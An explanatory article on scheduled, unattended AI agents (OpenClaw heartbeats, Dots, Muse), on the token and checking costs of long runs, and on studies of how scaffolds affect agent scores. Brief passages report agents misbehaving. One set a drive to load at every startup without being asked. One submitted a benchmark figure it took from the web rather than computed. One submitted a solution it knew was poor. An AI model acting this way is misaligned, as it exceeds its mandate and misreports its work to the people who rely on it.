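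The Gateway also contains the scheduler. It saves jobs in a database so that they survive a restart. One sample job runs at seven every morning, Los Angeles time, with the instruction "Summarize overnight updates", and posts the result to a Slack channel. A job can run in an existing conversation or start with an empty history each time. A job can also run without a model, like the script in OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* that checks the length of a queue every 15 minutes and sends its output to Telegram.

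Users can create jobs themselves, and the agent can propose them. If someone makes a similar request several times, the agent offers to schedule it and restates the plan in plain words, including the time. Once the user agrees, the agent creates the job, runs it immediately as a test and removes it if the test fails. The model looks for repeated requests because of an instruction in its prompt, and no separate software detects them.

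### One heartbeat, from timer to message or silence

The heartbeat is a recurring job that wakes the agent to see whether anything needs doing. It began as a special feature with its own settings and a checklist file called HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the documentation from late November 2026, describes it as an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check", which the setup program creates once and which normally runs every 30 minutes. In outline:

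```
every 30 minutes, while the Gateway is running:
    if the user has set active hours and it is outside them:
        skip this check
    if the agent is busy:
        wait, then try again
    if the checklist exists but is empty:
        skip this check
    reply = agent_loop(instruction, checklist, conversation)
    if reply is "NO_REPLY":
        send nothing
    otherwise:
        send reply to the owner
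    record the result
```

Suppose the agent's checklist is to look for blocked work and report only changes that need action. The job comes due at ten o'clock while the owner is chatting with the agent, so the Gateway delays it. The Gateway tries again after 30 seconds, then at longer intervals of up to five minutes. When the agent is free, the Gateway sends the model the instruction, the checklist and the main conversation.

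From here the run works like any other. The model might request a tool that lists the project's open tasks, find one waiting for a decision and write two sentences about it. The Gateway sends those sentences to the owner as a direct message.

Half an hour later the job comes due again. If nothing has changed, the model should reply "NO_REPLY", and the Gateway sends nothing. The model can also record a result without sending a message. The owner has seen one message from two runs, and each run used at least one model call.

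### What the timer does and what the model decides

A message like this comes from a scheduler and a standing instruction to the model to look for problems, though to the owner it can look as if the agent thought of the problem unprompted. The scheduler runs "inside the Gateway process, not inside the model", according to OpenClaw's documentation.

OpenClaw's developers made the agent less forward by rewriting a few sentences of that instruction, without changing the model. In the first days of January, the default prompt in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) told the model to consider outstanding tasks and "Checkup sometimes on your human" during the day, so an agent that sent a friendly question in the afternoon was following its instructions. By autumn, the default in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* was much narrower. It told the model to follow the checklist, avoid repeating old tasks from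 earlier chats and stay silent if nothing needs attention. Owners who want a friendly check-in now have to schedule one.

Once a run starts, the model still decides whether something on the list deserves attention, chooses which tools to use and writes the message. With a vague instruction and broad access, those choices can lead to actions nobody intended, as when the Hugging Face researcher's agent set a new drive to load at every startup.

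The model can also influence when it next wakes. OpenClaw lets a user set a minimum and maximum wait for a job, and during a run the model can propose a time for the next check. If the minimum is 15 minutes and the model proposes 10, the scheduler waits 15. If a user runs the chat command "/loop" without an interval, the model can choose any wait between a minute and an hour. The model can make these proposals only during a run, and the scheduler discards them if the run fails.

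Permission works much as it does in other runs. A job that an agent creates can use only the tools the agent had at the time, and the agent can't add more later. If a command needs approval, the run sends a request to the owner and waits. If the owner chooses "Always allow", later runs of that job can use the command without asking. Deleting the conversation in which a job began doesn't delete the job, though OpenClaw displays a warning about this.

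For jobs that start with an empty history, the scaffold also tells the model that nobody is there to answer questions, so the final reply must be the finished work, not a plan or a request for more information. If the first reply is only a promise of a result, such as "on it", the scheduler normally prompts the model once more before sending anything.

### Scheduled runs as a product feature

Other open agents work similarly. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a command that makes the company's agent, Hermes, repeat one instruction at a set interval, such as checking a deployment every ten minutes. Hermes inserts the instruction into the conversation as an ordinary user message when it is idle. It has a separate scheduler for jobs that should start with an empty history.

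Cron can start any agent with a headless mode, so commercial coding agents don't need a scheduler of their own. OpenAI still built one into its workspace agents, which use Codex. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* reports that teams can run them on a schedule or have them respond to requests in Slack, and that they keep working while the user is away. Unlike OpenClaw's owners, their users don't have to keep a computer on, because the agents run in OpenAI's cloud.

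In September 2026, two large companies brought the same arrangement to people who had never used a terminal. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". It can book, buy and negotiate. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each user's agent has its own virtual machine.

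OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which its announcement, *Introducing dots*, calls "always-on agents". The Japanese version, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. In one of the company's examples, a user asks a Dot to keep watching an internet bill. If the price rises, the Dot can flag the increase and look for a better deal, even after the user has closed the app.

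Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that a new Dot could at first use only its own virtual computer and asked for permission as tasks required other tools. Dots do much of their searching and monitoring unattended, but OpenAI keeps the user involved when money changes hands. In another of the company's examples, from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy, but starts the refund request only after the user approves. US subscribers must also approve purchases, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

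At first, personal access to Dots required a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would show how people used it. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

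Muse is free for most users. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure fits an outside estimate from the same week by the research firm Sensor Tower.

Regular use is lower. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of the people who created a Muse use it daily, which would be roughly 2.5 million, according to Сизов (2026) in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. Internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that more than 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. None of these figures counts runs that began without a prompt, so they measure how many people have an agent that can run unattended but not how much unattended work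 it does.

### What breaks

The simplest fault is a stopped process, which can be hard to notice. OpenClaw's schedules work only while the Gateway is running, so nothing happens if the computer is off or asleep. If a heartbeat usually sends no message, its owner can't tell from silence alone whether the agent found nothing or never ran. The Gateway keeps a history of runs and can send alerts about failed ones, but it can't send alerts while it is down.

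After a restart, an interrupted run may already have done part of its work. If the run was a timed agent job and hadn't delivered its result, OpenClaw tries it once more and tells the agent to check what it has already done. But the documentation contains no guarantee that each action will happen only once, so an agent that sent an email just before a crash might send it again. OpenClaw doesn't automatically repeat interrupted shell commands, so those can stay unfinished until someone checks.

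Cloud agents can keep working while a laptop sleeps, but only on tasks they can do in the cloud. Voorhees's Dot could use files and apps on a Mac only while the ChatGPT app was open there, and it could connect to one Mac at a time. To switch to another Mac, the user had to give permission from that Mac, which was awkward for someone working in a coffee shop.

An expired login can stop the work while the timer keeps running. In other cases the agent finishes, but the result never arrives because the messaging service rejects the Gateway's expired credentials. A person at the screen would log in again. For unattended runs, Nous Research suggests its own model service, which renews logins automatically.

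Schedules can be wrong without producing an error. One DEV Community user had a job running at 7:00 a.m. UTC for two weeks before noticing that this was 2:00 a.m. local time. Cron's notation is also easy to misread. OpenClaw, like standard cron, runs "0 9 15 * 1" at 9:00 a.m. on every 15th and every Monday, although the line looks as if it means only a 15th that falls on a Monday. The job then runs five or six times a month instead of at most once, which matters more if the agent sends invoices than if it summarises the news.

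Memory degrades more gradually. The same user ran recurring jobs in the main conversation, where every run added to the history, and noticed worse responses around the third week. Starting most of the jobs with an empty history helped avoid this build-up, but a job that starts this way has no record of whether it reported the same problem yesterday unless it is given one. OpenClaw's scratch notes are a compromise, though the agent has to keep them up to date.

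OpenClaw's redesign created another way for instructions to go out of date. Its upgrade tool copies a supported HEARTBEAT.md checklist into the new job and archives the file. After that, the scheduler no longer reads the file, so if someone follows a guide from early 2026 and recreates it, their checklist will have no effect on the next heartbeat.

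## What an unattended run costs

An agent that wakes every half hour makes at least 48 model calls a day, even if its owner never receives a message. Running it unattended also takes hardware, the work of writing or installing the scaffold, and a person's time to check and repair the results.

The scaffold costs almost nothing to install or write, and an ordinary laptop can run it because the model normally runs on a provider's machines. Anthropic's *Pricing* also lists a hosted agent at $0.08 an hour plus the price of its tokens. Idle time is free, and a full day of continuous work costs $1.92 before tokens.

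### The 2023 estimate

Xiao based the figure of $14.40 for a small AutoGPT task on GPT-4's prices in April 2023, which were $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. The calculation assumes that every step fills the model's 8,000-token context window, with 80% of the tokens in the prompt and 20% in the reply:

```
prompt:   6,400 tokens × $0.03 / 1,000 = $0.192
reply:    1,600 tokens × $0.06 / 1,000 = $0.096
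one step:                                $0.288
50 steps:                                $14.40
```

That assumption probably makes the estimate too high. The reply in Xiao's example is a little over a hundred words, or perhaps 200 tokens. With replies that short and prompts still full, 50 steps would have cost about $10.

The small context window also limited the price of each step. AutoGPT couldn't send GPT-4 more than 8,000 tokens at once, however long it ran, so 500 steps would have cost at most ten times as much as 50. A step can cost much more when an agent keeps its full history.

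### Why long runs grow expensive

The scaffold sends the history again at every step. If the first prompt has s tokens and each step adds k more, the prompt at step i has s + (i − 1)k tokens. Over n steps, the total is:

```
input tokens = ns + kn(n − 1)/2
```

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. If the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each later step adds 1,000, a run of 50 steps sends 1.325 million input tokens in total. A run of 500 steps sends 125.75 million, about 95 times as many. The last prompt of the longer run has 501,000 tokens, which would fit in the million-token context windows of several current models.

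In measurements too, models read far more than they write. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a test by the Belgian research institute imec, ran Claude Code with an open-weight model on 64 coding tasks. The model read 445.8 million tokens and wrote 3.72 million, or about 120 tokens read for each one written.

Providers reduce this cost through prompt caching. After the model processes a prompt, the provider keeps the intermediate results for a while. If the next call begins with exactly the same text, the model processes only what follows it. This suits the agent loop, which normally only adds to the end of the prompt. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to store text for five minutes and twice the ordinary price for an hour. Reading it back costs a small fraction of the ordinary price.

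Caching makes each repeated token cheaper, but repeated tokens still grow with the square of the number of steps. In *Two Meters* (2026), the developer paddo priced ten days of personal Claude Code logs at Anthropic's list rates. Over 8,002 turns with Claude Fable 5, cache reads made up 67% of the cost, cache writes about 20% and output 12%. Anthropic then cut the price of cache reads by three quarters in its next model, Fable 5.1, which saved paddo 43% on the same kind of work.

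Summarising the history slows the growth itself. If the scaffold in the 500-step example replaced the history with a 3,000-token summary after every 50 steps, the run would send about 15 million input tokens, including the calls that write the summaries. Its cost would grow roughly in proportion to its length, but the agent would lose whatever the summaries left out.

### The same runs at late-2026 prices

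Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists cache writes at $10 per million tokens for five minutes of storage, or $16 for an hour.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is one of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot also sells access to it for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). At those prices, the 400,000 tokens in Xiao's estimate would cost $1.44, a tenth of the 2023 figure. TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists cache reads at $0.20 per million tokens and cache writes at $2 for five minutes or $4 for an hour.

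The table applies these prices to the example runs. It assumes that half of the 1,000 tokens added at each step are model output and half are tool results, and that cache-write prices replace the ordinary input price. It also assumes that each wake-up is one call with 10,000 tokens of input and 500 of output.

| Run | Fable 5.2, no cache | Fable 5.2, cached | Kimi K3.1 Pro, no cache | Kimi K3.1 Pro, cached |
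|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | $11.60 | $1.76 | $2.90 | $0.61 |
| 500 steps | $1,016 | $40 | $254 | $29 |
| 500 steps, summarised every 50 | $132 | $19 | $33 | $7 |
| 48 wake-ups in a day | $4.80 | $1.21 | $1.20 | $0.37 |

Without caching, Kimi costs a quarter as much as Fable. With caching, it costs more than two thirds as much on the 500-step run, because most of the bill is for cache reads and both companies charge $0.20 per million tokens for those.

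The cached prices in the last row assume a one-hour cache that each read renews, because a five-minute cache would expire between half-hourly wake-ups. Prompt size affects these costs more than the choice of model does. If every wake-up sent a main conversation of 100,000 tokens, a day on Fable without caching would cost about $39.

Caches can also fail during a run. If a slow test keeps the agent waiting for more than five minutes near the end of the 500-step run, the cache expires, and storing the history again costs about $5, compared with $0.10 for reading it. A date or an ID that changes near the start of the prompt is worse, because the provider can't reuse anything after it. imec found that a fault of this kind in one release of Claude Code cut the share of input read from the cache from 97% to 30%. At 30%, the 500-step Fable run would cost about $900 instead of $40.

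Real steps can be larger than those in the example. paddo's turns on Fable 5.1, each apparently a single model call, cost $0.26 on average, while the cached 500-step run on Fable 5.2 averages $0.08 a step. At list prices, the usage in the ten days of logs comes to roughly $3,700. A subscription limits the bill, but the run can stop when it uses up the allowance. One user quoted by paddo reported that eight parallel subagents used up a five-hour allowance in eight minutes. An overnight run that did this would have to wait for the allowance to reset.

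Much cheaper models are available for simpler work. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) calculates that a million input tokens plus a million output tokens cost $12 with Kimi K3.1 Pro but $0.75 with DeepSeek's latest Flash model at off-peak hours. DeepSeek charges twice as much at peak times, so an agent working through the night can save money by starting later. Anthropic's half-price batch service is less useful for agents because it processes requests with a delay, and each step of the loop has to wait for the one before it.

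### Running the model oneself

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are free to download, but all 1.56 terabytes have to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X GPUs for Kimi K3, which is the same size as K3.1 Pro. Eight of Nvidia's previous-generation B200s have about 25 gigabytes too little memory, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

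Spheron, which rents out GPUs, charged $53.92 an hour for eight B300s on 12 November 2026, or $1,294 a day. A day's rental costs as much as about 45 of the cached 500-step runs from Moonshot. This was a "spot" price, meaning the provider can take the machines back without notice. Each GPU holds a different part of the model, so losing one stops the model, which makes spot rental a poor fit for an unattended agent.

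Renting GPUs makes more sense for an organisation that can keep them busy. Spheron measured a cost of $6.65 per million output tokens with 64 requests running at once, compared with Moonshot's price of $10. Someone running a single agent would pay for all of that capacity but leave most of it unused.

Smaller models cost far less to run. imec ran Qwen3.8-27B on a single Nvidia H200 at $4.54 an hour, with eight agents sharing the GPU. Running all 64 coding tasks cost about $10, compared with an estimated $98 at Anthropic's token prices, and the model solved 44% to 52% of them, depending on the scaffold.

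imec left out runs with one fault that would have raised these costs. One or two agents using a scaffold called Pi repeatedly got stuck and produced the same sentences over and over until a four-hour limit ended them. Keeping the H200 running for those four hours costs about $18, more than the whole set of tasks normally does. A provider charging by the token would bill for the repeated sentences too, which is why a spending limit like mini-SWE-agent's $3 is useful in an unattended run.

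### The price of a success

Evaluations usually report the cost of an attempt, but a user wants a finished task. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the user needs 1/p attempts on average, so a success costs c/p on average. An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $4 per success.

imec gives $0.35 and $0.70 as the cost of a resolved task with another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in its cheapest and most expensive scaffolds. Those figures are really costs per attempt, since they divide the GPU bill by all 64 tasks. Divided by the 33 and 32 tasks that the agents solved, the costs are about $0.69 and $1.41.

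Ranking models by cost per success can also reverse their order by token price. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model's change to an open-source project is good enough for the project to accept. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" setting for reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5, whose tokens cost half as much, averaged $12.82 at its maximum setting. Both scored about 45.5%, so a success cost roughly $15 with Fable and $28 with Opus.

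A higher effort setting doesn't always raise a model's score. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored below the 49.1% it reached one setting lower, so each success cost more than $91 on average.

The formula holds only if someone or something recognises the failures and each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. The second condition often doesn't hold. If a model always solves half of a set of tasks and never solves the other half, its success rate is 50%, but retrying doesn't help. Some failures seem to be random. In imec's tests, the agents that got stuck were working on different tasks each time, so a second attempt would probably have helped.

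Good automated tests make it cheap to recognise failure. Without them, a person has to check each attempt, and a success costs (c + h)/p, where h is the cost of each check. The published evaluations measure tokens and GPU time but not checking time, so any value for h is a guess. If a programmer paid $60 an hour takes 15 minutes to review each attempt, a success with Fable on FrontierCode costs about $48, of which $15 is for the model and $33 for the programmer. This leaves out the time to repair bad work and any damage from mistakes the programmer misses.

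Checking therefore limits unattended work more than any other cost, except on very long runs or where software can judge the result. Many tasks besides coding also need checking. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, so a client would have had to reject or repair more than half of its work.

Cheaper tokens can remove only part of this cost. In the FrontierCode example, making the model free would lower the cost per success from $48 to $33. Raising its success rate to 90% at the current price would lower that cost to $24.

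## How much the scaffold adds to the same model

A better scaffold might raise an agent's success rate without the expense of a better model. Changing the scaffold while keeping the same model is also the most direct test of the claim that the loop is trivial. If the claim is right, a model should do about as well in a plain loop as in a scaffold that a company has spent years refining.

Researchers were estimating such gains before agents worked well. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed ways of improving a finished model, including tools, prompting methods and scaffolds. Because results on different benchmarks are hard to compare, the paper converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement.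 If a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and a model trained with ten times as much computing power would score 50% without a scaffold, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 10.

Most of the methods had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues cite a figure of about 10 for LATS, a 2023 agent scaffold. But these estimates apply to the models of the time, and some of the methods involved training the model further as well as adding new software around it.

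### Plain loops against commercial scaffolds

METR measures most time horizons with two general scaffolds of its own, a ReAct loop and Triframe. Some people doubted the results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, a METR researcher compared Claude Opus 4.5 in the ReAct loop and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex.

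Triframe does more than a plain loop before each action. It uses one model call to suggest a strategy, several to propose actions, and more to rate the proposals, then carries out only the highest-rated one. Codex is closer to ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but its model can start subagents to search code or plan.

Each time horizon comes from a limited set of tasks, so luck accounts for part of any difference between two scaffolds. A bootstrap estimates how large that part is. The researcher resamples the results at random many times, so that in each sample some results appear more than once and others not at all, and checks which scaffold has the longer time horizon each time. A clearly better scaffold would have the longer one in nearly every sample.

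Claude Code was ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the draws, and Codex was ahead of Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, though either scaffold in each pair could still have a modest advantage. The GPT-5 comparison is also weak evidence about plain loops, because Codex was simpler than Triframe.

METR lists several limits. The commercial scaffolds may need more than the token budgets it set, which were 8 million for Opus 4.5 in both scaffolds and 16 million for GPT-5. However, quadrupling the budget for Opus in Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result. GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might benefit more from Codex than GPT-5 did, though the researcher doubted it would more than double the time horizon. The software connecting the two products to the tests was also rough, and prompting the agents not to give up early might have helped.

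The transcripts suggest that the commercial scaffolds had no clear lead partly because people mostly use them interactively, checking on the agent as it works. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, as if a user were there to reply. In one run, Opus in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

The SWE-agent project claims on its page for mini-SWE-agent that the hundred-line agent "beats Claude Code and Codex on DeepSWE", but gives no scores. The public leaderboard can't confirm this, because all its current entries use mini-SWE-agent, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety found that GPT models did better in Codex on SWE-Bench Pro.

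### A new scaffold or just another run

An agent can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore compared changing the scaffold with running the same one again. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

On the 45 hardest problems, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of the problems, from solved to unsolved or the reverse. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of easier problems, with these success rates:

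| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 78.2% | 69.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 79.3% | 71.5%, 70.3% |
| OpenCode | 93.4% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 70.1% | 66.6% |

Two figures in a cell come from separate runs. The Opus column covers 391 problems and the others about 445.

Across the four models, the average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from -0.9 to 1.2. Yet Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. This is strong evidence that a plain loop is enough for repairing known bugs.

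The DeepSeek column also shows that a single run can mislead. In the first run, no two scaffolds were more than 0.2 points apart. When Liu and Han repeated the test, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some scaffold effects were too large to dismiss in this way. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by eight to nine points, probably because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a reply reached the maximum length, as Claude Code did. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at that limit, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest problems, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, so a scaffold that suits one model may not suit another.

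*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an even smaller role for the scaffold. The researchers ran three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three open scaffolds (mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi). Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for scaffolds. But two of the models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which limited how much either the model or the scaffold could change the success rate. The weakest model, Inkling, solved 84% in Pi and 92% in OpenCode.

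The gap between the best and worst scaffolds in imec's test of Qwen3.8-27B was about five tasks out of 64, which could easily be due to chance.

### Web research and office work

Bug fixing suits a plain loop because a shell gives the model nearly everything it needs. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports tests on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop. In the second, the model worked in turn as a planner, an actor and a rater of its own progress. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

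On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% in the scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The prediction held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps for the same three models were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on those questions, so the large gaps may be related to Claude models or to how the test ran them.

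The 28-point gap combines the effect of the loop with that of the tools, because the test gave the scaffolds different tools. The ReAct loop had a browser that the model had to operate, while the other scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds isolates the structure of the loop, and for Opus those two had similar effects.

A software error also ended many of the Claude runs, mostly in the planning scaffolds, when the model tried to fetch web pages. The 28-point gap excludes those runs, and counting them as failures halves it to 14 points. That penalizes scaffolds for an error they didn't cause, but excluding the runs could inflate the planning scaffolds' scores, because questions that require fetching pages may be harder than the rest.

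Starace also ran all the models with reasoning switched off, partly to control costs. A scaffold that requires a written plan may then make up for reasoning that current models normally do by themselves. In a possible example from Liu and Han, turning off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but made little difference in Claude Code or OpenCode.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gaps on 274 tasks that included office work such as cleaning sales data and collecting documents. It tested ten models in seven scaffolds and gave partial credit for unfinished work. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5 to 9.5 points. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65 in OpenCode and 26 in Goose, another open-source agent.

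Contrary to Starace's result, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds. But each combination of model and scaffold ran only once, and even seven equally good scaffolds would score somewhat differently by chance, so the smaller gaps between the best and worst scaffolds are probably overestimates.

### The CORE-Bench episode

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Its makers usually ran models in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, which uses Hugging Face's smolagents library. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent but 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code. Correcting the grading of eight tasks and removing a ninth raised the Claude Code score to 95%.

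Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code seemed to have nearly doubled the model's score. The same switch raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's by almost 10 points. The benchmark's makers suggested that newer Claude models might be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped older models but hindered newer ones.

Neither explanation fits the later results very well. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, repaired the benchmark further by correcting errors, closing shortcuts and adding ten tasks. The models did as follows on the 39 tasks of the new version:

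| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code or Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 95% | 85% |

The Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 ran in Codex. The gap for Opus 4.5 fell from 36 points to 8 points, or three tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved every task in the old scaffold. Some of the runs used different reasoning settings, and the tasks had changed, but much of the original gap probably depended on flaws in the benchmark.

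GPT-5.4 scored 44 points higher in Codex than in CORE-Agent at the same reasoning setting. One task shows how a scaffold can cause a model to fail. The agent had to run a paper's code and report a measure of accuracy, but CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published results and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 ran into a similar fault in the same scaffold, replaced the broken links and got the right answer.

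The scaffold also seemed to influence how models handled errors. Agents that fixed the cause of an error succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that abandoned the paper's code and rewrote it. Agents in Codex fixed the cause 82% of the time, compared with 49% for those in CORE-Agent.

### The price of the same accuracy

CORE-Bench is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost and runs many models in more than one scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues analysed its data on 18 models. In the strongest cases, moving a model from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. By their estimate, the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold drop equals roughly two years of progress.

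They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after accounting for the benchmark and the cost of a run. Benchmark and cost alone explained about 52% of the variation. They measured performance as the logit of accuracy, ln(p/(1 - p)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%.

This doesn't mean the scaffold matters more than the model in general. The calculation may understate the model's effect, because stronger models tend to cost more per token and cost therefore already reflects part of the difference between models. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's.

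The choice of baseline matters even more. Most of the comparisons start from one general-purpose scaffold, in which the model does everything by writing Python. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on that choice, and that the specialised scaffolds may fit their own benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere. A scaffold can look very good beside an expensive or awkward baseline without being better than mini-SWE-agent. Some of the savings may also be easy to reproduce. For example, Nadgir and colleagues found that CORE-Agent did not use prompt caching.

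Other cost comparisons give a smaller range. Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest when running Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much when running GLM-5.3-Flash. The extra spending on GLM brought no detectable gain in success. Despite its long instructions, Claude Code wasn't always the most expensive, because with some models mini-SWE-agent took more steps and built up a longer history.

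In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models on 50 terminal tasks. For one of the models, they reported 28,000 tokens per solved task with Goose and more than a million with OpenCode, though success rates differed by only two points. This 40-fold difference probably comes mostly from how the tokens were counted. Goose's figure works out at little more than 700 tokens a turn, which is too few if the scaffold sends the history each time. In *Harness-Bench*, Goose averaged 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000.

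### When the scaffold makes a difference

A scaffold matters most when it gives the model something it can't easily make for itself. A model with a shell can already search and edit files in many ways, so special commands for those tasks add little. A web search tool or a working link to the data is harder to replace. A scaffold can also keep a model from using its full ability, as OpenCode did by cutting off replies that were too long.

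How a scaffold manages memory can also matter. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one scaffold on 169 bug-fixing tasks, with a context window of only 20,480 tokens. The version that kept the full conversation solved 43 tasks, while the one that shortened old tool results and responded when the agent got stuck solved 72. This is a large gain on the kind of work where Liu and Han found almost none, but few current models have such a small window.

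These results support a limited version of the claim that the loop is trivial. For a strong model on a coding task, a scaffold with a hundred lines of code and a shell can match a commercial product. On other work, the model still needs suitable tools and a scaffold without serious faults, and choosing a better scaffold can save money even when it doesn't raise the success rate.

### Models trained with their scaffold

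Developers can also adapt the model to the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude. An outside developer could copy the scaffold but not the training. Gundlach and colleagues can't tell from their data whether Anthropic already benefits from adapting the two to each other.

Smaller models can come to depend on a particular scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested open-weight models in four scaffolds, including some trained on recordings of successful runs in OpenHands. One of these solved 49.7% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands but 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Another fell from 52.6% to 8.4% in OpenCode, mostly because the scaffold couldn't read the format of the model's tool requests. Before this training, the models varied less across scaffolds, though one still fell from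 29% in OpenHands to 8% in mini-SWE-agent.

*CoTrace* (2026) found a similar pattern after training a model and its scaffold together. Two trained versions solved 10 and 12 more tasks than the original on one benchmark. On another benchmark, in the ordinary scaffold, one did no better than the original and the other solved about one more task out of 89. The tasks changed along with the scaffold, so the scaffold may not account for all of the lost advantage.

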